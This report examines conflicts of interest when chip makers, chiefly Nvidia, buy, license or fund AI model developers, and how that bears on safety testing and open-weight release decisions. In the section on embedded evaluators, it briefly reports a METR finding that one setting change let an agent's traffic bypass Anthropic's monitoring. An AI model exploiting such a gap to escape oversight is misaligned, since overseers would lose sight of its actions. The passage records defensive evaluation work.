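# Conflicts of interest in AI safety evaluation and release when chip makers buy model developers

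## What is a conflict of interest, and who decides whether an AI model is released?

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company produces by running training software over text, code and images on specialised chips. The company then tests the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour (a safety evaluation) and decides whether, when and in what form to release it to the public. A conflict of interest exists when the people who test the model or decide on its release also stand to gain from a particular answer. The issue took a new form in 2026, when Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, paid for one model developer's technology and staff and agreed to buy the main site where developers share open models.

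### From training to release

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, employees use the model while the company tests its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) and monitors what it does. In the last stage, external deployment, the company focuses on preventing misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

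The tests follow a safety framework, which is a developer's published rules for testing models and for what must happen before release. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI looks for four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. Severe harm includes a single incident in which the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has set tiers for every risk except manipulation, which has none yet, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. In biology, a tier 2 model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and a tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

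Before deployment, staff run tests whose scores are used as a proxy for the dangerous ability. A high score does not prove that the model has reached a new tier, so the company may add slower evidence from experts who attack the model to expose its weaknesses, or from third-party evaluations. It then reaches what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, the company does not deploy the model. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This process leaves a lot of room for judgment, from which tests to run to what counts as "acceptable".

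Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people with the final say are therefore also responsible for the business. Nvidia has its own approval levels. Such rules can still constrain a company. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which meant that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The finding committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards on a valuable product, although OpenAI had assessed its own model under thresholds it had written.

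Outside evaluators assess models at the developer's invitation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, outside assessments can confirm a company's results, add an independent method, or supply expertise that the company lacks. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests on subjects from deception to laboratory planning. But developers' written commitments to outside evaluation are loose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

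### Online access and open weights

The form of release matters as much as the date. With online access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, block an account, fix a fault or withdraw the model.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, copy and run them on their own machines. The developer can't change or recall those copies. Taking down the original page stops only new downloads from that page, and a repaired version helps only the people who choose to install it. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, and so remove safeguards that the developer trained in. OpenAI treats a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later get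 more out of the same model. When the weights are public, other people can apply those tools and techniques without the developer seeing the results.

A developer therefore has to consider what a hostile user could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves at release. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see whether it would cross the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the methods and results and made 17 recommendations. The review was a real but narrow check. OpenAI set the guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to the company for approval.

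Releasing a dangerous model's weights is harder to correct than withholding a safe model's, because a developer can release weights later but cannot take them back. Open weights do let outside researchers examine a model without asking permission, which they usually cannot do, but only once the release is irreversible.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often have financial ties to drug companies. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, quoted in *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden*, described conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The US Institute of Medicine built on his work in a 2009 report. The report's chapter on definitions, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing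 Conflicts of Interest*, refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, a slightly weaker requirement than a tendency.

The primary interest is the purpose the judgment should serve, such as a patient's welfare or the soundness of a study. Secondary interests include money, career advancement and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and the committee did not think it more corrupting than the other secondary interests. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* adds that an interest can become a conflict only when other people depend on the interested person's judgment. Release decisions meet that condition because hardly any of the people a model affects can test it before release.

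The definition of a conflict of interest was made for doctors, who accept that the patient comes first, whereas a company has owners who expect a return. The definition arguably still fits a developer that publishes a safety framework with a level of risk beyond which it will not deploy, because the developer has accepted that safety comes first in that decision. Profit is then the secondary interest. Some arguments for release, however, are not about profit. If a model would help people defend their networks, delaying it also harms the public, and the National Academies would call a clash between the duty to prevent harm and the duty to provide that help a conflict of obligation. A chip maker that praises open models for their public benefit may be right about the benefit and also profit from it.

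A conflict of interest does not require bad faith. The committee says one exists "whether or not a particular individual or institution is actually influenced", and identifying one is a judgement about the situation, not the person's character. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* likewise treats the potential for bias as enough, for organisations as well as individuals. The National Academies reject a common defence, that people accused of a conflict should be judged by their motives or the quality of their decisions. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, least of all an institution's, and people can be influenced without noticing it. Many decisions are close calls that most people cannot check, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done, which is decisive for an open-weight release.

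Whether a conflict exists and how severe it is are separate questions. The first depends on facts about ownership, pay and authority, which are often public. The committee measured severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person deciding has more discretion. Harm is more serious when the primary interest is more important, more people are affected, and there is less accountability. A release decision involves a lot of discretion, for the reasons above, and an open-weight release of a capable model can also affect many people.

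Showing that a conflict of interest changed a decision requires evidence about that particular decision, such as a test dropped or a warning overruled for the sake of sales. Once a secondary interest has distorted a judgment, the committee treats the case as another kind of offence, such as misconduct or malpractice, with its own procedures. A conflict can exist without such evidence, and a strong one is a reason for safeguards, but it does not prove that any decision was distorted.

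### The conflict every developer already has

The leading AI companies have what *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* calls a "structural conflict of interest", because each competes on ability, speed and market share and also decides when its own systems are too risky to release. Safety teams can come under pressure to test less or sign off early to meet a launch date.

A developer already has a conflict of interest before a chip maker buys it. The purchase may add to that conflict, since the chip maker can profit from the chips a model's users need as well as from the model. It may also reduce the conflict, because a rich parent company can fund a delay, while a start-up that is running out of money may have to release its model. The fair comparison is with the same developer under its previous owners, not with a developer that has nothing at stake, because no such developer exists.

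### Who does the testing, and what makes a tester independent

The obvious remedy is to have someone else do the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* distinguishes first-party testing by the developer, second-party testing by its contractors, and third-party testing by outsiders with no commercial or contractual ties to it. An in-house team knows the model best but depends on the company for its salary. A paid contractor is somewhat more independent but wants to keep the developer as a customer. Non-profits such as METR and Transluce do not answer to shareholders, though they still need funding, as well as access from the developer. Government institutes are publicly funded. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both found problems that developers fixed before release. This is good evidence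 that outside testing can work, but it doesn't show how often developers learn of a problem and release the model anyway.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the government institutes, but safety claims do depend on these sources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing that access or facing legal threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds reports of very short deadlines and of limits on what evaluators may learn about a model.

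Most outside testers have worked through an interface, seeing the model's answers but not the company's internal workings. In 2026 some began working inside AI companies. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment. METR found, among other flaws, that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. An outsider without that access would have had little chance of spotting this. A later investigation at OpenAI lasted six days, and the evaluators could not query the model involved.

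OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026. It lists METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the company Goodfire as assessors and provides for conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people work inside OpenAI for four months with the right to explain publicly what limits they faced. That right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether a result came from a restricted assessment.

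An evaluator is independent when its pay, access and tools do not depend on the result or on the company tested. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie its pay to its findings. It also says that the evaluator should keep editorial control and be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unwelcome result. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) held that one organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit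 it. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, does not let developers redact unfavourable findings and keeps some of its test questions private.

By that standard, few evaluators are fully independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, with ordinary conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine. AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, whereas the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one assessment of Anthropic that Bak-Coleman cites, an evaluator was in talks about a job there, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment remained "No". An evaluator's hope of being invited back is even harder to regulate, because there is no contract to disclose.

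Bak-Coleman's other complaint is about companies that are not being tested. AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling its evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A tie to the maker of a competing product counts as relevant, and a member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. The same wider view is needed for chip makers, because they can profit from a verdict on a model they neither built nor own.

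## Which model developers have chip makers bought, and on what terms?

Nvidia has put money into many of the best-known American model developers, but none of its 2026 deals has yet made it the outright owner of a company that trains general-purpose language models. It licensed Poolside's technology and offered jobs to most of the engineers. It bought Kumo AI, whose models make business predictions, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which mostly hosts models that other people made. Journalists have also reported talks with two more developers, Reflection AI and Inception. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in AI chips, went further in 2024, when it bought the Finnish language-model developer Silo AI whole. (Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own both chips and models, but they got there mostly by designing chips for their own data centres.)

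The terms matter here because they settle who can approve, delay or stop a release.

### How a lost chip cluster led to the Poolside deal

Jason Warner, a former technology chief of the code-sharing site GitHub, and Eiso Kant founded Poolside in 2023 to build models that write software, mainly for governments and defence companies. Training such models takes thousands of chips, and Poolside planned to build its own data centre. The Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* reports that the company announced a 2-gigawatt complex in Texas, which CoreWeave, a firm that rents out computing power, would fill with Nvidia chips. The plan failed in late 2025. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Poolside could not bring the first cluster online by CoreWeave's deadline, and the two companies ended their contract. A $2 billion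 funding round, to which Nvidia might have contributed as much as $1 billion, also stalled. Potential investors doubted that Poolside could match the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Poolside's founders later gave their investors a simpler account in a letter quoted by the AI newsletter Latent Space. They wrote that they had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GB300s, a recent generation of Nvidia chips, due to come online in January 2026. They missed the date and lost the cluster. The founders stress the lack of money more than the newspaper's sources, who stress a missed construction deadline. CoreWeave said only that the companies had chosen different paths. Neither the founders nor the newspaper's sources suggest that Nvidia withheld chips to force a sale.

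Poolside later released an open model, Laguna, but its founders concluded that they could not keep up. They wrote that with 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s they could build a model to rival the current frontier, but that next year's frontier models would need a cluster more than ten times larger. Money alone would not fix this, because data-centre space and contracted computing power were also short. This explanation is plausible, but it is also what one would expect in a letter to shareholders, since the founders blame the market and don't mention the investors who had doubted the company's models.

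*Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports the terms of the August 2026 deal as given in the founders' letter. Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Model Factory, the software Poolside used to build its models, and offers jobs to 109 of Poolside's employees. Nvidia, already an investor, also invests $1 billion in the remaining company at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which would buy a little under 8 per cent. Poolside plans to distribute the $6 billion to its shareholders by the end of 2027, so the licence fee will not pay for the chips it lacked. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, so the fee equals less than five days of its revenue.

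The letter calls the deal "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (the purchase of a company mainly for its staff). The deal is formally not an acquisition, because Poolside still exists, its founders are staying, and the company can keep using Model Factory or license it to someone else. The claim that it is not an acquihire is harder to accept. A few weeks before the deal, Kant said on Latent Space's podcast that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, including him, had worked on the company's model. If that was still true in August, Nvidia made offers to nearly all of them. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* says the 109 were involved in making Laguna. They are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open-weight models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by 권 (2026) in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*. The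 group probably includes people who tested Laguna as well as people who trained it, because Kant's count covered the whole technical staff and he had also been recruiting for evaluation roles.

Nvidia had used the same structure twice before, both times with hardware companies. In 2025 it paid about $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica and hire its chief executive and other staff, and then a reported $20 billion for a licence and senior staff from Groq, which makes chips for running models. "We haven't acquired Groq," an Nvidia spokesperson told PYMNTS at the time. By August 2026 investors valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion, which suggests how much of a company's value can leave with a licence and key staff. Dina notes that such deals can avoid the regulatory review that a purchase brings, and the US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia designed the Groq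 deal to do so.

Groq's chief executive moved to Nvidia, whereas Poolside's founders kept their company, though most of its technical staff received offers to leave. Poolside therefore still has the people who would approve a release, but it may not have enough people to build its next model.

### The outright purchases: Kumo AI and Hugging Face

Kumo AI was a small company that trained models to make predictions from a firm's own records, such as which customers will leave or which borrowers will default. Its users included DoorDash and Reddit. *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the three founders moved to Nvidia in May 2026, citing two people familiar with the deal. Nvidia declined to comment and did not disclose a price, though PYMNTS cites a reported figure of $400 million. This was a full purchase, but Kumo is a marginal case for AI safety because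 its models can treat people unfairly but are unlikely to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Hugging Face is much larger and runs the main website where developers publish and download open models. In its announcement of 3 September 2026, Nvidia put the price at $12,930,300,000 and said that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Fortune (2026) calculated the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and inferred that Nvidia was paying more for the site's position in open AI than for its current business.

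About $11.9 billion of the price goes to Hugging Face's shareholders. The rest, up to $1 billion, is a retention programme that pays employees in shares if they join Nvidia, according to a PYMNTS report citing Reuters. Such programmes are common in technology deals, but this one would give the people who run the site a personal stake in Nvidia's share price. Conflict-of-interest rules in medicine require people to disclose stakes of this kind. Co-founder Clem Delangue told CNBC, in remarks carried by DW, that the three founders and the rest of the staff are all due to move to Nvidia. He said the aim was to keep running a neutral platform there, and Nvidia has made a similar pledge.

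Nvidia already owned part of Hugging Face, having joined Google and Salesforce in a 2023 funding round that raised $235 million and valued the company at $4.5 billion. In 2025, Hugging Face turned down another $500 million from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation, according to Outlook Business, which cites an earlier *Financial Times* report. Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm backed Hugging Face's most recent round and will receive part of the proceeds from the sale, according to SiliconANGLE. The sale will make Nvidia the sole owner.

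Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to a company regulatory filing cited in Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*. The deal still needs regulators' approval. By late October the Justice Department was asking questions but had not made the formal "second request" for documents that opens an in-depth merger review (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*).

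### Reported talks with Reflection AI and Inception

Reflection AI would be a more direct test of the question, because it trains large open-weight models. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in 2024, and it released its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. Five days later the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was in early talks with the company. As relayed in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026), the possible outcomes ranged from a full purchase or a licence-and-hire deal to a larger stake or an order for more chips. Bloomberg's source mentioned only the last two and said the sides had not agreed terms. Unlike a chip order, a full purchase would give Nvidia authority over Reflection's releases.

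Nvidia has already invested $800 million in Reflection and led its $2 billion funding round in October 2025. Laskin said in April 2026 that Reflection's latest round valued it at $25 billion before the new money. Reflection also trained Beam on Nvidia chips, which it rents from Elon Musk's SpaceX for $150 million a month under an agreement that runs through 2029, according to Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*. Six months of that rent exceeds Nvidia's total investment in the company. Reflection has secured the kind of computing power that Poolside lost, but it has to keep raising money or earning revenue on a large scale to pay for it.

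The *Financial Times*'s sources thought an agreement could come within weeks. *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) still described the talks as early-stage on 30 November, though it relied on the same two news organisations. Neither company appears to have announced a deal. A deal cannot affect the release of Beam, whose weights are already public, but it would matter for Beam's successors.

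The reported deal with Inception is smaller and seems closer to completion. On 20 November The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* cited three people with knowledge of advanced talks for Nvidia to buy the company. Three university professors had founded Inception two years earlier. ChatGPT and Claude produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while Inception's Mercury models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines many tokens at once over several passes. Inception says this makes its models five to seven times faster than conventional ones.

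Inception's founders would probably join Nvidia and their team might work on Nemotron, according to IT之家's *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Information's story. It adds that the price might include extra awards tied to performance. Neither company had commented, and it was unclear whether Mercury would survive as a separate product. Inception offers Mercury through online services, whereas Nemotron is open-weight, so the deal could put the same research into models that nobody can withdraw if they prove unsafe. If the performance awards depended on shipping a model by a certain date, they would also give the team a personal reason to resist a delay.

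### Minority stakes, loans of credit and chip orders

Nvidia's largest investments in model developers are in companies it does not control. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the "frontier AI labs", the developers of the most advanced models. That is about four times the price of Hugging Face. She did not break the total down by lab. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on the call that two of these companies would probably go public soon, which Axios' *What we learned from Nvidia's big day* (2026) took to mean OpenAI and Anthropic. Going public would probably force them to disclose more about who owns how much of each company.

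The investments tend to come with computing contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and that Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud and to working with Nvidia on future chips. The $10 billion is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much Nvidia has paid. In March 2026 Nvidia made a second investment, of an undisclosed amount, in Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines will install at least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips from early 2027. Chip orders of this size are measured by the electricity the chips draw, and 1 gigawatt would supply roughly 750,000 homes.

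Nvidia has also invested in the French developer Mistral. Mistral and Thinking Machines belong to the Nemotron Coalition, a group that Nvidia launched in March 2026 to share data, expertise and computing power for open models. Membership ties their work to Nvidia's, but there is no sign that it gives Nvidia a say over the models they release under their own names.

OpenAI has the most extensive arrangement. Kress said that its existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing power. OpenAI also wants to lease a campus in Ohio for 20 years, but it lacks the financial record that lenders want for so long a commitment, so Nvidia is guaranteeing obligations for the land, power and buildings of about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. In return, the campus will host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions, Jon Peddie Research reports from Kress's written comments.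 Nvidia will also provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts for a second lab, which Kress did not name. She expected the labs that rely on such support to bring in roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business next year.

AMD has bought one model developer, paying about $665 million in cash in 2024 for Silo AI, which had trained open language models for several European languages. AMD's deal with OpenAI, announced in October 2025, could give the developer a stake in the chip maker, the reverse of Nvidia's investments. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrants cover up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each, and take effect in stages as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. They give AMD no authority over OpenAI, but they give OpenAI a financial interest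 in AMD's success. OpenAI, which tests its own models, could therefore profit from chip sales even though no chip maker owns it.

### How much control each tie gives over a release

The table orders these ties by the formal authority they give a chip maker over whether and when a model comes out.

| Form of tie | Cases | Formal say over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | AMD and Silo AI; Nvidia and Kumo AI; Nvidia and Hugging Face (agreed, not complete); Nvidia and Inception (reported talks) | The chip maker decides, or chooses who decides |
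| Licence and hire | Nvidia and Poolside; one reported option for Reflection AI | Full say over what the hired staff build next; none over the old company's models |
| Minority stake | Nvidia in OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines, Mistral, Reflection AI and Poolside | A shareholder's vote if the shares carry one; otherwise none |
| Chip supply or credit support | Nvidia and OpenAI; Nvidia and Thinking Machines; AMD and OpenAI | None |

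An owner can replace a developer's managers, set the budget for testing and apply its own release rules, or it can choose to leave all of these alone. Hugging Face doesn't fit the top row well because most of the models on its site belong to other people. Owning it would let Nvidia decide what the site hosts, but each developer would still decide whether to publish.

A licence-and-hire deal splits authority over model releases between the two companies. Nvidia will decide when to release any Nemotron model that the former Poolside engineers help to build, just as if it had bought Poolside, while Poolside still decides about Laguna. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in Laguna next year, Poolside would be expected to publish a repaired version, but most of the people who know how to make one might be working for Nvidia. The licence lets Poolside keep its tools, which helps, but it would also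 need people to retrain the model and test it again.

The influence that comes with a minority stake is the hardest to judge, because none of the announcements and reports above states whether Nvidia's shares come with votes or a board seat. Even with votes, a stake the size of Nvidia's new one in Poolside would be too small to decide anything alone. Shareholders also rarely vote on products, and at most companies management decides on releases. A board seat would matter more than votes, since a director can see test results, ask why a launch is late and help choose the chief executive. An investor with neither can still have influence if the developer hopes for its money in the next funding round.

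A supplier, as in the bottom row, has no vote on a release but can still influence it, because a developer that cannot get chips may have no model to release. Poolside lost its independence as a builder of frontier models after losing a cluster, without any shareholder having to outvote its founders. Nvidia expects demand to exceed supply at least until its 2028 financial year ends in January 2028, so its decisions about who gets chips first will matter until then. OpenAI would find it difficult to move 12 gigawatts of planned computing to another supplier, especially where the building's lease largely excludes other suppliers' equipment.

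The dependence is mutual, however. A supplier that expects a quarter of its business from a few labs can't easily punish one of them, and OpenAI has AMD as a second source. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has used chip supply to speed up, delay or shape a model's release. A large supply contract may give a chip maker more practical influence than a small shareholding, but people outside the two companies probably wouldn't see it.

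## How could a chip maker's profits affect which models it builds and releases?

A chip maker with authority over a model's release may make different decisions than the developer's previous owners did, because it makes money from chips. Somebody has to buy or rent chips to run the model, so a chip maker can profit from a model it gives away, whereas a developer with no chip business has to earn money from the model itself.

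### Free models and the demand for chips

Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheaper flights bring hotels more guests, for example, so hotel owners benefit when airlines cut prices. Models and chips are complements because developers use thousands of chips to train a model, and every answer the model gives takes more chip time. A chip maker therefore gains when models are good, cheap and easy to obtain, whoever makes them.

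Jensen Huang made this argument himself in July 2026, saying that "Free AI should be great for chips" (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and the shares of Nvidia and other chip companies had fallen. Investors feared that more efficient models would need fewer chips, but Huang said they had it backwards.

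Either side could be right. Suppose a new model needs a fifth as much chip time per answer. Chip demand falls by 80 per cent if people ask for the same number of answers as before, and rises only if they ask for more than five times as many. Nvidia's sales have grown enormously since January 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek caused a similar fall in its shares. That fits Huang's view, but it doesn't show that cheap models caused the growth, because the leading developers were also competing to train bigger ones.

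### Why Nvidia says it gives models away

About 500 people were working on Nemotron more or less full-time in January 2026, when Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president who helps lead it, spoke to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. Catanzaro gave two main reasons for the company's expense.

Nvidia trains its own models partly to learn how to design its chips. The chips speed up some kinds of calculation and not others, so its engineers need to know what future models will require, such as how precise the numbers must be or how much data will pass between chips. Customers such as Meta know some of this, but they spent a lot to learn it and don't share it. Catanzaro said that training models was essential to the company's future, and was "a business decision" and not charity.

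The other reason is to enlarge the market. Catanzaro said that any growth in AI is an opportunity for Nvidia, although not an automatic one. Nvidia can publish training data and methods that most developers keep to themselves because it makes its money from computer systems, while other companies may depend on selling access to a model. According to a later interview with Catanzaro in the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, every team that adopts open models and builds its own AI may become a customer for computing power.

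Nvidia has done this before with CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips for general calculation. Catanzaro began using CUDA as a graduate student in 2006, after Nvidia's chief scientist visited Berkeley to promote it. Lambert suggested that Nvidia benefits in the same way when AI research happens on its chips rather than AMD's. Catanzaro replied that the company was "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community" and wasn't thinking about how to prevent competition.

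Nvidia has to train models to learn what chips to design, but it does not obviously have to publish their weights. According to ByteByteGo, Catanzaro argues that a team can easily fool itself about a model it keeps private, and that outside users keep the team honest. An online service would provide much of the same feedback, and Nvidia could withdraw it if something went wrong. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang ruled out becoming a service provider. Nvidia's main reason for making releases it cannot take back is therefore probably to enlarge the market.

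When Stratechery asked whether Nvidia could produce a leading open model, Huang also said that "winning that space is not important to us". He said that somebody had to make open models and that Nvidia was capable of it. Five months later, Nvidia paid $6 billion for Poolside's technology, which suggests that it cares more about the quality of its models than his remark implied.

### The open letter and the Nemotron Coalition

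Huang also argued publicly for open models in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July that he says he co-wrote. The first version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. Tom's Hardware reported that the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models at the time.

The signatories say that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or depending on one supplier. They concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in open ones. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions"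 on open models and to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing power.

The safety argument for open models is serious, and it works best for flaws that can be repaired. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, where a volunteer finds a bug and users install the correction. Releasing a corrected version wouldn't solve the problem of a model that can help make a weapon, because the people who want that ability will keep the old copy.

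The letter's request for more computing power would create chip sales if granted. But Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed the letter and sell no chips, so the request doesn't make it a sales document. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* also names Google and OpenAI as supporters of open access. However, some signatories had close ties to Nvidia, which had invested in Mistral and Reflection AI and announced its purchase of Hugging Face less than six weeks later.

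In the Axios interview, Huang also urged Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos to "everyone" as an online service. Anthropic had restricted the model, which has strong hacking abilities, to selected users. Huang argued that companies should make powerful models safe through testing and quick repairs, and that holding Mythos back achieved little because open models were available. Nvidia would gain from selling the chips that a wider release required and from its investment in Anthropic, while Anthropic would take most of the blame for any misuse. There is no evidence that sales were Huang's motive, and he may simply think the danger is small.

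NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition in March with eight founding members, including Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab and the coding company Cursor. In the first project, Nvidia and Mistral develop a base model, train it on Nvidia's cloud service and publish it, while other members supply data, tests and expertise. Nvidia's next model family, Nemotron 4, will build on that model. The partners now also include the data company Databricks and the security firms CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (凤凰网, 2026).

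Members can use a strong base model without paying to train one, and Nvidia gets other companies to build products on a model it has tuned for its chips. The arrangement could help safety, because security firms may notice flaws that Nvidia's staff miss. But if Nvidia held back a model for more testing, it might delay its partners' products as well as its own.

### What Nvidia has actually built

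If chip profits influence which models Nvidia builds and releases, one would expect it to publish weights, favour designs that need a lot of computing power, and use number formats that suit its own chips.

Nvidia publishes model weights, and had released more than 500 models on Hugging Face by September 2026, according to the announcement of its purchase of the site. This is weak evidence that it publishes them to sell chips, because Meta and several Chinese developers have also published weights with no chips to sell.

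The evidence goes against the simple prediction that a chip maker would build models that need more computing. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for any one token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model produces text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three Chinese open models of similar accuracy. Nvidia ran the tests on its own chips and used its own software only for Nemotron, so the comparison may favor its model. Even so, its engineers were clearly trying to use less chip time per answer. In December, Nvidia promised that Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, would generate tokens five times faster. It also announced a small model that reduces the computing AI agents use by making quick decisions for them, such as whether a request needs a larger model.

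A chip maker has good reason to make its models efficient, because users of free models can switch easily and would soon leave a wasteful one. Making a model faster also tends to lead to more computation. Catanzaro told ByteByteGo that "the fastest model is the smartest model", because a faster one can learn from more data and think longer about a hard problem at the same cost. Nvidia designs its main models for agents, which may work on a task for a long time, so each task needs many more tokens even though each token needs less chip time. A chip maker will therefore probably favour models that cost little per answer and that people use a great deal. This is hard to test, because developers that sell no chips are building agents too.

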